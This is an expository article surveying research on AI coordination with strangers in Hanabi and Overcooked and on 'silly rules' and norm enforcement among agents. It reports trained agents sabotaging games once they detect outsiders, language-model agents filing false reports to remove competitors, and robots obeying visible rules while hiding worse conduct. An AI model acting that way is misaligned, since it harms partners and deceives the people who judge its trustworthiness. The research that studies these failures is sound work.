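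In a small game, Alice sees a cat or a dog, each equally likely, and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can turn on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, or quit and earn 1 point. Bob can decline to guess and earn 0.5. Agents trained by self-play use the light as a code and earn 10. But "on" means cat in half the training runs and dog in the other half, so agents from different runs score 10 or −10 together and average about 0.

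Under off-belief learning, Bob treats the light as random. Guessing would then average 0, so he takes the 0.5 instead of guessing. Alice can expect 0.5 from using the light, 1 from quitting and 10 − 5 = 5 from removing the barrier, so she removes the barrier in every run.

In theory, the method has a single solution for any given assumption about past play. The designer can also apply it repeatedly, with each level building on the one before. A level 2 agent, for example, interprets past actions as if a level 1 agent had taken them, so it expects partners to share useful facts. The table includes games with an agent that researchers had nudged towards colour hints and games with a behavioural clone of human players.

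| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With colour-hinting agent | With human clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

Level 1 scores nearly 21 without conventions, so sharing conventions adds only three or four points to a team's score. Other-Play agents do badly with the colour-hinting agent because they usually learn to signal "play" with number hints, and scrambling the colours does not change that habit.

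Off-belief learning can't determine which side of a corridor to take. When both parties move simultaneously and only once, there are no past actions to reinterpret, so the method is the same as self-play. A designer can make the program treat one party as moving first, but then the order may determine the result.

### A simpler method catches up

In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary self-play can do as well if training gives agents a larger bonus for varying their actions. Suppose two players earn 2 if both choose A or both choose B, and lose 2 if one chooses A and the other B. If either chooses C, they earn 1. With a partner who still picks evenly among the three, A averages (2 − 2 + 1)/3, or about 0.33, and C earns 1. A large bonus keeps both players close to random long enough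 to learn that C is better, instead of settling on a convention of choosing A or B. After training, the agent always takes its most probable action.

In two-player Hanabi, agents with a small bonus scored 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play. With a bonus five times as large, they scored 24.48 in self-play and 24.45 in cross-play, a higher cross-play score than any earlier method had reached. The researchers also proved, for a simplified form of training, that a large enough bonus always leads to the same policy, one that treats symmetrical options alike.

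That policy may be poor. In a version of the light game where removing the barrier subtracts 8 from the score, the best solution without a code scores 2. Alice instead learned to quit for a score of 1, because she couldn't rely on a partner who was still acting partly at random. In Yokai, a bonus large enough to make the agents compatible kept them from learning to play well.

### Joining players who already have conventions

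Separately trained agents can now play two-player Hanabi together almost as well as they play with copies of themselves. But people who play seriously have their own conventions. Many players on the website hanab.live learn a published system called the H-Group conventions. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) used 101,096 two-player games from the site to build stand-ins for these players. They first trained behavioural clones, then improved them with reinforcement learning that penalised departures from the human style. Other researchers can test agents against the stand-ins but can see only 1,858 of the games.

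| Agent | Human games used | Average score with stand-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with a clone as partner | 101,096 | 22.59 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 0 | 21.04 |
| Trained with a clone as partner | 1,858 | 19.41 |
| Other-Play | 0 | 13.91 |
| Self-play | 0 | 10.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 0 | 9.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 5.43 |
| Clone | 1,858 | 2.12 |

An agent with a good model of the group's conventions scored about 1.5 points more than the best agent with no information about them. The advantage may be smaller with real people, because the researchers built the stand-ins for human players from the same games the agent learned from, which made its model of its partners unusually accurate. With only 1,858 games, the same approach did worse than off-belief learning. Telling the language model DeepSeek-R1 the conventions nearly doubled its score, but it played only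 100 games and still lost at least half of them outright.

Off-belief learning does well here partly because many human conventions extend literal meaning. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, calculated how likely each played card was to fail given only literal information. Human players failed 26 percentage points less often than this calculation predicted, compared with 1.6 points for level 1 agents and 22 for level 5. In situations common to people and agents, people were not significantly closer to level 5 than to level 2.

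The main exception was a category of plays that includes the finesse. When people played a card that no hint had touched, right after a colour hint about a different card, they failed 5.7% of the time, compared with the 69.6% expected from taking the hints literally. Plays that followed a colour hint about another card made up 2.64% of plays by humans and 0.28% of those by level 5. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that an agent that interprets each hint as the act of a fixed earlier policy may be unable to represent a hint about one card that is meant to convey something about another. People on the site learn the finesse because others teach it to them.

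Expert players also have trouble with strangers. *Human-Regularized Search and Learning* reports that anonymous partners of varied skill scored higher with two AI agents built from human data than with experts who had played for over 500 hours. With expert partners, the experts seemed to do better than the agents, though each group played few games.

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), which reports these results, says a likely reason is that many advanced players mostly play with people they know and work on their strategies together after games.

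### When to avoid an arbitrary choice

These results suggest that an agent should avoid arbitrary choices when it meets a complete stranger, as in the lever game, but that when it joins a group that already has conventions, it should follow them. An agent that ignores those conventions misses signals that everyone else understands, and the others may read too much into the signals it gives.

In both cases the agent is trying to get the highest average score. The cases differ in whether the agent has information that makes one of the equivalent conventions more likely than the others. Past play provides that information in an established group, but the agent has none in the lever game, so each of the nine levers is equally likely to be the partner's choice.

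Knowing that a group has a convention is of little use to a newcomer who doesn't know what it is. Suppose a share s of the players in a club always choose lever 3, and the rest choose the lever that pays 0.9. A newcomer who knows this averages s with lever 3 and 0.9(1 − s) with the other, so lever 3 is better once s is above about 0.47. If the newcomer knows that the club has a favourite among the nine but not which one, a guess averages only s/9, and the 0.9 lever remains the better choice until s reaches about 0.89.

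The case for the 0.9 lever also depends on the partner reasoning the same way. Treutlein and colleagues note that an agent whose partners all come from ordinary self-play should pick at random among the other nine levers, because none of those partners will choose the 0.9 lever.

A robot in a corridor where 80 out of 100 people keep right should also keep right, because it has information about other people's choices that the lever players lack. A few observations can be enough to learn which side people drive on, but an agent trained on 1,858 games learned the H-Group system less well than one trained on 101,096 games.

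### Language models that assume a convention

An agent can also go wrong by acting as if it shares a convention when it doesn't. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) had language models play the light game with one another. Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, noted that neither code was inherently better, then used "on" for cat anyway. GPT-5.2, as Bob, took "on" to mean dog and called that the natural convention. Pairs of different models scored well below the 5 points they could have earned by removing the barrier.

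Some models that wrote programs to play the game matched the animals to the light settings in alphabetical order. That could work as a focal point, but the order depends on the language. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, while in German "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat).

Models played worse when told that their partner was a copy of themselves. GPT-5.2 went from removing the barrier about 75% of the time to about 5%. It turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so the light carried no information even for a copy. More capable models did not reliably do better. Two small models found the safe solution by themselves, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the barrier far less often than GPT-5.2.

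Hayler and colleagues then gave all the models the same written instruction to avoid any signal that an equivalent one could replace and any division of roles that the players could swap. The models now consistently removed the barrier and earned 5. The instruction did harm in games where partners could form a convention as they played, because the models kept taking the safe option and never formed one.

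## The shared kitchen: adapting to a partner's habits

Partners who play together for a while can settle on conventions that neither had at the start. Researchers often study this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup earns both players 20 points. At each step, a player can move one square, stand still, or use whatever is in front of them. If two players try to enter the same square, both stay where they are, according to *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024).

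Unlike Hanabi players, both cooks can see everything. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that any trouble in coordinating therefore comes from the partner's behaviour, not from hidden information.

The rules leave much for the players to settle. One can stay at the stove while the other fetches and serves, or each can do a bit of everything. In a kitchen called Coordination Ring, the floor is a narrow loop. The players can both walk clockwise or both anticlockwise, but if they walk in opposite directions they meet head-on. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a central counter is quicker than carrying them round it, so the players need to agree on where to put them down.

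A partner's habits matter more in some kitchens than in others. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) paired simulated partners with one another in the five standard kitchens. Distinct styles of play appeared only in Counter Circuit and in Forced Coordination, where a counter separates the players and neither can serve a soup alone. A good score in the other three kitchens is therefore weaker evidence that an agent can cope with unfamiliar habits.

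### Agents that expected copies of themselves

Carroll, Shah and colleagues built this test for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) to find out whether self-play, which had produced programs that beat experts at Go, would also produce good teammates. They suspected it would not, because an opponent's mistakes can only help an agent that expects perfect play, while a teammate's mistakes hurt both players. In their example, an agent chooses a path that would give both players a reward of 8 if its teammate then made the best move, but the teammate makes the other move and both get 1.

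The researchers recorded 12 to 17 long games between people in each kitchen, split them in half and trained a behavioural clone on each half. One clone served as a training partner and the other as a stand-in for people in later tests. They compared three kinds of agent. The first learned by self-play. The second learned in a population of agents that trained with one another, while the program kept replacing the worst with altered copies of the best. The third learned by reinforcement learning with the training clone as its partner.

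The self-play and population-trained agents did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the stand-in. The agent trained with a clone did far better with the stand-in than either of them did. Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each person paired with one kind of agent. The agent trained with a clone scored highest in three kitchens and roughly matched the best of the others in the remaining two. Its overall lead over each of the others was statistically significant, though smaller than in simulation.

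In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh later paired these kinds of agents with each other. The table shows the average number of soups per game.

| Kitchen | Two population-trained agents | Two agents trained with a clone | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 4.93 | 4.83 | 3.75 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 4.33 | 2.95 | 2.58 |
| Coordination Ring | 3.04 | 2.81 | 2.29 |
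| Forced Coordination | 4.30 | 2.06 | 1.44 |
| Counter Circuit | 3.99 | 2.20 | 1.17 |

In every kitchen, the mixed pair made fewer soups than either matched pair. If only skill mattered, a mixed pair should do at least as well as two of the weaker agents. The shortfall suggests that the partners' habits clashed, as happened when an agent trained to drive on the left joined a group that drove on the right.

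Carroll and colleagues saw such clashes with people too. In Coordination Ring, self-play agents had usually learned only one direction of travel for each part of the job, and they kept bumping into the person until the person gave way. People learned to work round these habits, which may be why the differences between agents were smaller than in simulation. The agent trained with a clone was more flexible. When fetching a soup, it stuck to the shorter route, but when carrying onions, it tended to go whichever way the person went.

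However, *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared how much of the delivering and pot-filling each player did, and found that clones covered only part of the range seen in real people. Clones also don't adapt to their partners, so an agent trained with one can't learn that people do.

### Working out what kind of partner this is

An agent trained with a single model of people cannot represent differences between partners. This matters in ad hoc teamwork, in which teammates work together for the first time without agreeing on a strategy beforehand. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) sets this as a challenge for AI researchers and gives the example of strangers in a foreign park who rush to help an injured cyclist. They share a goal, but nobody knows who has a phone or who can give first aid.

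"Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams: Collaboration without Pre-Coordination" (2010) proposes comparing two agents by taking a team that can do the job, replacing one random member with each agent in turn, and recording the team's score. After many teams and tasks, the agent with the higher total is the better teammate. In ad hoc teamwork, the agent's designer has no say in how the teammates work, whereas designers in zero-shot coordination can at least agree on a training method.

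The classic approach assumes that a new partner will resemble one of several known types. *Making Friends on the Fly* (Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2017) gives the agent a model of each type, either written by a programmer or learned from past teammates. Each model assigns a probability to every action in every situation, so the agent can update its belief in each type whenever a teammate acts. One version of the method then responds to the most likely type. Another plans by simulating many possible futures, drawing the teammates' type for each according to the agent's current beliefs.

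Suppose that a cook in Coordination Ring is either a clockwise or an anticlockwise walker, with equal probability. A clockwise walker sets off clockwise 90% of the time, and an anticlockwise walker does so 10% of the time. The agent sees its partner set off clockwise. By Bayes' rule, its belief in "clockwise walker" becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

so the agent should walk clockwise too. A second clockwise trip raises the belief to 0.988.

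Bayes' rule can be too harsh when the models are rough. If a model gives probability 0 to something the partner does once, the agent rules out that type for good, however well the model predicted everything else. Barrett and colleagues therefore multiply the weight of each type by

1 − η(1 − P)

where P is the probability that the model gave to the observed action and η is at most 0.5. With η = 0.5, the first clockwise trip multiplies the two weights by 0.95 and 0.55, so belief in "clockwise walker" rises only to 0.95/1.5, or 0.63. It takes five clockwise trips to reach 0.94. But an action that a model had considered impossible only halves the weight of that type.

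The researchers tested this in a game in which four agents try to catch a randomly moving target by surrounding it on a 20-by-20 grid. The teammates were 29 programs that students had written for a class, without planning for them to work with strangers. The agent had models of only four types of teammate, and none matched the students' programs. Even so, teams that included it caught the target 13.36 times in 500 steps, compared with 9.97 times when the fourth member behaved like the other three.

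A rough model of a partner can evidently be good enough, and copying a partner isn't always the best way to fit in. Copying works for choosing which way to move around a kitchen, but if two cooks both wait at the stove, neither will fetch the onions.

### What the task requires and what the partners have settled on

A partner may fit none of the known types, and then the agent has to learn new habits. It should not have to relearn how to make soup as well. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, split an agent's neural network into a task module, which it uses with everyone, and a separate module for each partner. In situation s, the probability that the agent takes action a with partner i is

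π_i(a | s) = g(a | s) h_i(a | z) / Z_i

Here g comes from the task module and h_i from the partner's module, z is information that the task module passes on, and Z_i makes the probabilities add up to 1.

During training, an extra term pushes g towards the agent's average behaviour across all its partners. If only one action works, the agent takes it with everyone, so g puts nearly all its weight there. If two actions work equally well and half the partners have settled on each, g gives each about 0.5, and the choice depends on the partner's module, h_i. If h_i gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the agent takes the first action 90% of the time. With a stranger, the agent keeps g, which covers what the task requires, and starts a fresh partner module, so it only has to learn which of the workable options the stranger uses.

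The researchers tried the method on a matching game, a block-placing task and a one-colour version of Hanabi, but not on Overcooked. With new partners, agents with the extra term generally did best. However, the method requires the partner's identity, so a robot that works with several people would first have to recognise them.

Shih and colleagues also tested whether people carry habits over to a new task. In 23 pairs, partners worked in separate rooms and tried to pick the same good option. They saw each other's choices after every try but could not otherwise communicate. After five tries at each of three situations, the pairs moved on to a new task. In one new situation the two good options were the same as before, and in another they were different. On the first try, partners matched much more often when the good options were the same.

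All the participants kept the same partner throughout, so the result doesn't show whether people keep such habits only for the partner they formed them with. Someone who has just succeeded with an option might also try it with a stranger. Moving half the participants to new partners between the tasks would test whether the habit depends on the partner.

### Training with conventions that clash

Another way to prepare an agent for strangers is to train it with many different partners. But partners can differ in ways that don't affect coordination. Two cooks may take different routes to the same pot without getting in each other's way, and an agent that can work with one can work with the other. Sarkar and colleagues therefore count two conventions as different only if players who follow one score badly with players who follow the other. Their program trains conventions one after another, rewarding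 each for its score in self-play and penalising it for its score with the most compatible earlier convention.

Agents can exploit this penalty, because the easiest way to score badly with outsiders is to recognise them and stop cooperating. For example, a cook might begin every game by leaving a plate in an odd place. A partner from the same training run picks it up, but anyone else ignores it, and the first cook then does nothing for the rest of the game. Sarkar and colleagues call such a sign a handshake. Two conventions that use different handshakes may divide the cooking in the same way and still score nothing together. An agent that trains with them sees little of the variety it will meet in people, who don't sabotage a game when a partner misses a signal.

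The researchers' method, CoMeDi, closes the loophole with what they call mixed-play. In the opening part of a mixed game, each move comes at random from either the new convention or the earlier one. At a random moment, without warning, both players switch to the new convention, and from then on training rewards them for a high score. A cook who sees the plate lying untouched can no longer conclude that cooperation will be penalised, because the game may be about to switch. The program minimises

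L = −J(π, π) + αJ(π, π*) − βJ_M(π, π*)

where J(π, π) is the new convention's score with itself, J(π, π*) is its score with the most compatible earlier convention π*, and J_M is its score after the switch in mixed games. The weights α and β set how much the last two terms count.

The effect of β can be seen in a small game where two players on a line of five squares try to land on the same square, and a player who steps off the line ends the game with a large penalty. With β = 0, players using a new convention deliberately stepped off in 16% of games with players using the earlier one. With β = 0.5, none did, and two players using the new convention earned a perfect score together. With β = 1, players using the new convention played exactly like those using the earlier one in 24% of games, so some variety was lost.

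For Overcooked, Sarkar and colleagues generated eight conventions, trained one agent on all of them, and compared it with three other agents. Twenty-five people played two 40-second games with each agent in each of two kitchens. The table gives the average number of soups.

| Agent's training | Cramped Room | Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Clashing conventions with mixed-play (CoMeDi) | 4.72 | 3.68 |
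| Clashing conventions without mixed-play | 4.28 | 2.48 |
| Conventions that differ in their actions | 3.36 | 2.24 |
| Self-play | 3.68 | 2.08 |

In Coordination Ring, preventing sabotage made more difference than any other change. People also did better there with CoMeDi than with an expert human partner. The expert averaged 3.25, but played in person with eight other people.

The researchers then estimated which of the eight conventions each person's games in Coordination Ring most resembled. For 20 of the 25 people, it was the first, the ordinary self-play convention. Yet the self-play agent did worst in that kitchen. Nobody kept to one convention throughout, so the self-play agent probably failed when people departed from the one it had learned. However, the estimate comes from games with the CoMeDi agent, and some people may have been adapting to that agent.

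### One partner, many kitchens

Carroll and colleagues had suggested that an agent trained in many kitchens might need more general habits, and that self-play might then be good enough. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ different kitchens. The agent practised only with itself, but the layout kept changing. In a single kitchen, two copies of an agent can memorise a private routine, such as going to the third square from the left. That routine is useless in a new layout, so the agent has to respond to where the pots, the onions and its partner are.

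Forty people played in Coordination Ring and another 40 in Counter Circuit, neither of which the agent had seen in training. It scored higher than agents that had trained in the test kitchen by self-play or with a varied population, but lower than E3T. That method makes one partner act partly at random during self-play and trains an agent to predict its partner's actions. But E3T and the population-trained agent both scored zero in 100 new kitchens, even with other programs as partners.

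People rated the many-kitchen agent higher than E3T, and it bumped into them least often. Jha and colleagues think it learned a general norm of keeping out of the way. That norm is closer to a courtesy than to an arbitrary convention, because it helps equally whether the partner walks clockwise or anticlockwise. But the agent scored lower than E3T, and the researchers suggest this was partly because it went along with people who had poor plans.

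### When both players adapt

Adapting to a partner works best if the partner isn't also adapting. Barrett and colleagues assume that teammates don't learn during a game, and Stone and colleagues warn that even a simple repeated game becomes complicated when a teammate may adapt.

Suppose two cooks meet face to face in Coordination Ring. If both politely turn round, they will meet again on the other side, like two people in a corridor who keep sidestepping into each other's way. Let the person turn round with probability h at each meeting and the agent with probability a. They end up walking the same way only if exactly one of them turns, which has probability

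h(1 − a) + a(1 − h)

With a stubborn person (h = 0.2), an agent that always turns succeeds 80% of the time, and one that never turns succeeds 20% of the time. With an obliging person (h = 0.8), these figures reverse, and the agent that always turns needs five meetings on average to succeed, compared with 1.25 with the stubborn person. An agent designed always to follow therefore works poorly with the most considerate partners.

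Memory keeps an agent from overreacting to a single detour. In the earlier example, an agent that has seen five clockwise trips changes direction only after seeing six anticlockwise ones. But if two such agents meet after equally long experience of opposite habits, they will still change direction at the same moment.

Two players can settle who gives way by using a difference they can both see, as people do in a queue. Carroll and colleagues' agent led when it was fetching soup and followed when it was carrying onions, so a person who noticed this could tell in advance whether to turn.

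An agent also needs memory to stick to what the pair has already worked out. The CoMeDi agent has no memory and chooses each move from the current state of the kitchen. One player complained that "you get into a flow, which the AI breaks after a while". *NestRL* (2026) proposes a way to train agents for mutual adaptation. It includes a kitchen where either cook can make any of three recipes, so the two have to agree on which to cook.

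People may do much of the adapting. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports that pairs of people improved from game to game as they worked out a shared strategy. When people played with an AI partner, they tended to take over the deliveries and leave the onions to the agent, with no visible effect on the score. They may have preferred making deliveries, or they may have done so because the agent didn't.

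## Rules that serve no purpose and what obeying them shows

A rule that mourners must wear black is a social norm. Someone who breaks it by wearing a red shirt to a funeral causes no trouble except other people's reaction, whereas two cooks who walk in opposite directions round a narrow kitchen get in each other's way.

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls a rule silly if nobody directly benefits when someone follows it. Following an important rule, such as a speed limit, directly benefits other people. The people who follow a silly rule may not find it silly, and may care about it deeply.

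Their main example comes from ethnographers' reports on the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke, although cold arrows work too. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine, and they shot most of their game with a shotgun. A robot that copied only what helps an arrow fly would drop many of these practices. One Awá man makes his arrows differently, 2.3 m long and with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he doesn't socialise with the rest of the village. His isolation may have come before the arrows, but the mockery shows that the others treat their way of making arrows as a rule.

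An agent that ignores a silly rule may lose the goodwill of those who follow it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that the group could lose something too.

### Why a group might need pointless rules

Their argument has five steps:

1. People benefit from belonging to a group only if its members enforce the important rules. A victim often can't deter a breach alone, so bystanders must be willing to punish it.
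2. Nobody knows how many of the others would punish a breach. Each member has to estimate this from experience.
3. Important rules provide little of this experience, because the situations they cover come up only so often, and a wrong guess about enforcement is costly.
4. Silly rules can cover many more situations, and a breach does no material harm.
5. People who enforce silly rules also enforce important ones.

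If all five are true, members can use reactions to silly rules to find out cheaply whether the group still enforces its important ones.

The fifth step is the easiest to doubt, because villagers might mock a man for his feathers and look away when somebody steals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume this step in their model, in which a member punishes either every breach or none. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* examines the related question of whether people who see others punish some breaches learn general rules of enforcement that they apply to new breaches.

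### Staying or leaving

In the simulation, members of a group of 100 meet in pairs, each time under a rule picked at random. One member is the potential victim and the other is a bystander. An outsider keeps the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the outsider keeps it and loses 1 when the outsider breaks it. If the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses. Punishers give up a small amount, c, at every meeting to show that they would punish, so members learn from each meeting even if nobody breaks a rule. A member can leave at any time, but can't come back, and gets 0 from then on.

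The density d is the share of meetings that fall under silly rules. Raising d adds silly meetings without removing important ones, so at d = 0.9 there are ten meetings for every important one. If we ignore c, membership is worthwhile only if more than half of the bystanders are punishers.

Suppose 60% of a group are punishers, and a new member starts with only a weak belief about that share, equivalent to two earlier observations. After ten important meetings and no silly ones, there is a 17% chance that the member wrongly puts the share below one-half. If 90% of meetings are silly (d = 0.9), the same period contains about 100 meetings, and the chance of this error falls to 2%. If only 40% are punishers, the chance that the member correctly puts the share below one-half is 63% after ten meetings and 97% after 100.

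The researchers simulated 1,000 groups at each setting, in three situations:

| Situation | Actual share of punishers | Members' initial belief | Effect of many silly rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable group | 60% | 60%, fairly sure | Harmful unless very cheap |
| False alarm | 60% | 60%, very unsure | More groups survive, if the rules are cheap |
| Real decline | 40% | 60%, very unsure | Groups break up sooner, if the rules are cheap |

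In the false alarm, about 75% of the groups with many silly rules (d = 0.9) and a low cost survived 250 important meetings per member, and the surviving groups averaged 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived. In the real decline, breaking up sooner was an advantage because members were losing by staying.

In the stable group, members had little left to learn, so silly rules mostly just lowered their payoffs. With c = 0.02, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly, while those with the fewest kept their size. A member is the victim in half of the important meetings and gains an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 in each of these, or 0.1 per important meeting. At d = 0.9, a punisher sends ten signals per important meeting and loses 0.2 on them. Punishers therefore do better to leave, and without them nobody enforces the important rules either.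 With c = 0.0005, the ten signals take away only 0.005, far less than the 0.1 gain.

When c is zero, adding silly rules never hurts, and as d approaches 1 it removes all uncertainty. In the proof, a member watches 1/√(1 − d) meetings and then decides whether to stay. At d = 0.9999, the member watches 100 meetings, of which an average of 0.01 are important, and so learns a lot at almost no risk.

These results leave out the burden of obeying. The person who has to follow the rule is an outsider to the group and has no payoff, so the hours an Awá man spends on arrows he won't use would not count. Including them would reduce the number of silly rules a group can sustain.

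### A poisonous berry and a forbidden one

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) found a different benefit in agents that had to learn how to punish. Groups of eight agents moved around a small simulated world, collecting berries of 24 colours worth 4 points each. One colour was poisonous, and a hundred steps after eating a berry of that colour, an agent earned only 1 point for each further berry.

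The poison is hard to identify by trial and error because the agent has usually eaten many other berries by the time it takes effect. The training method also discounts future rewards by 1% a step, so a loss 100 steps away counts for only 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) as much as an immediate one.

Agents could also fire a beam at one another; the user lost 20 points and the target lost 35. The researchers compared three conditions, with no forbidden berries, a ban on the poisonous berry alone, and a ban on the poisonous berry and one harmless one. Under either ban, the other agents saw an agent change colour when it ate a forbidden berry, and whoever hit it with the beam earned 15 points instead of losing 20.

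Agents learned to avoid the poison with either set of bans but never without one, because a fine of 35 points soon after eating is much easier to learn from than a delayed loss. Groups with the extra, pointless ban earned significantly more in total during the fourth, fifth and sixth tenths of training, although the difference in the sixth was no longer significant after correcting for testing ten periods. Later in training, they also ate fewer forbidden berries overall, even though twice as many colours were forbidden.

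Köster and colleagues attribute this to practice. Chasing and hitting an offender takes the same skill whichever berry the offender ate, so a second ban gives agents more chances to learn it. Once agents punish reliably, they learn to avoid the poisonous berry faster. To test this explanation, the researchers placed single agents in an empty room with one berry or one marked agent. Agents trained with the pointless ban were quicker to punish and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry.

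The benefit comes from the practice, not from the rule's lack of purpose. A ban on a second poisonous berry should give as much practice and also prevent some harm, but the experiment did not test one. The advantage in total reward was also temporary. Each correct punishment lowers the group's total reward by 20 points, and agents that already know how to punish gain little from more practice. The argument may therefore apply better to children and newcomers than to a settled group of adults.

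Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) varied the number of agents, the number of berry colours and the delay before the poison worked in an earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*. The pointless ban tended to help more in larger groups and when the poison was harder to identify, but not consistently. It helped most with eight agents, the number in the main experiment. Some groups with only the useful ban, but none with both bans, later went back to punishing agents that had done nothing wrong.

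The researchers supplied both the bans and the reward for enforcing them. They acknowledge that their results don't show how punishment began among people or that silly rules exist because of this benefit.

### Who pays for a pointless rule

Another explanation, which Köster and colleagues mention, is that following silly rules is a low-effort way to signal group membership, which helps members cooperate. The same rules also reveal who isn't a member, which puts newcomers at a disadvantage, especially when there are many rules. A newcomer who gets each of 20 rules right 90% of the time will get all 20 right only 12% of the time.

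A rule can also burden some people more than others. Requiring everyone to go bareheaded is no burden for most people, but it can shut out someone whose religion requires a head covering. In the berry world, every agent gives up the same colour out of 24, and neither model includes anyone for whom a rule is harder to keep.

Köster and colleagues reply that membership signals may play a role, but that a society needing only such signals would do better with few of them, so the number of silly rules needs another explanation. This doesn't answer the complaint about exclusion. A partial answer is that a larger group can limit what smaller ones do to their members. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, give the example of American religious groups, which may shun a member for dressing immodestly but may not break federal anti-discrimination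 law.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend that AI systems learn which rules are silly. When following every rule would be too burdensome, an agent should keep the important ones and compromise on the rest. It should also expect silly rules to vary from place to place for no particular reason. A hospital robot could then follow a dress code on an ordinary day and ignore it in an emergency.

### What a machine's obedience shows

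In the simulation, the outsider follows a rule only when the bystander would punish it for breaking it. Obedience is therefore evidence about the bystander, but not about whether the outsider is trustworthy.

A machine that always obeys can weaken this evidence. Suppose people follow a rule 90% of the time where enforcement is strong and 30% where it is weak. Seeing a stranger follow it triples the odds that enforcement is strong. If half the strangers are machines that always obey, the rates become 95% and 65%, and an observer who can't tell the machines from the people should raise the odds only by a factor of about 1.5. In the berry world, agents that never ate a forbidden berry would give the others no practice in punishing.

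Both arguments therefore support machines that help enforce silly rules more than machines that only obey them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave open whether large numbers of machines that ignore silly rules, such as self-driving cars among human drivers, would weaken a group as much as having fewer silly rules. They also ask whether rules that robots enforce would become fixed and lose their value as signals. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* raises a similar worry that a robot learning norms from children's stories written 20 years ago may preserve parenting norms that people have since dropped.

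Obedience to small rules is even weaker evidence about the machine itself. If careful people keep a dress code twice as often as careless ones, seeing somebody keep it doubles the odds that they are careful. But a company can program every robot to keep the dress code, including those that will break important rules, and then seeing a robot keep it doesn't change the odds that the robot will keep the important ones. A company with something to hide would have good reason to make its robots follow the visible rules. Neither of the two models addresses this objection, because both concern how rules affect a group.

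Language models may also obey a rule without recognising it as one. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed a model in a group that discussed difficult exam questions. The two established members ignored the model unless it followed an unstated rule, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". Models, including a leading one, mostly failed to learn the rule when they had only a record of earlier discussions. Adding a program that looked for the rule and edited the model's messages helped considerably, but results varied between models and kinds of rule.

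The researchers then gave the established members personal habits that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied those too, and the better they followed the real rule, the more habits they copied. Programs that compared accepted and rejected messages copied somewhat less. When the researchers limited answers to 200 words and added long-winded habits, such as writing a sonnet first, both accuracy and rule-following fell steeply, by more than half with the best-performing model, Gemma 4 31B. Part of the drop may come from the word limit itself, but children in an earlier experiment copied fewer pointless actions when copying put them at a disadvantage.

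A newcomer that writes "brimble" may have learned that the group requires it or may just be copying everything it sees. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues for studying what agents expect of one another as well as what they do.

### Agents that punish for their own benefit

In other recent work, language models can punish one another. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Warnakulasuriya and colleagues examined how different forms of punishment affect cooperation, and a 2024 study by Horiguchi and colleagues in which agents developed rules for punishing those who fail to punish. Such rules could replace the reward that Köster and colleagues had to supply.

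But agents may also punish for selfish reasons. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated agents that competed to market products, attract chatbot users or catch fish in a shared lake. Agents could report one another for breaking important rules, such as a ban on deceptive advertising, and any report removed the accused. Half the agents came from a model trained on bad advice and insecure code. In the marketing and chatbot games, these agents filed many false reports against competitors, and the system removed well-behaved agents almost as fast as badly behaved ones. In the fishing game, their reports were mostly accurate, probably because other agents' overfishing hurt them too.

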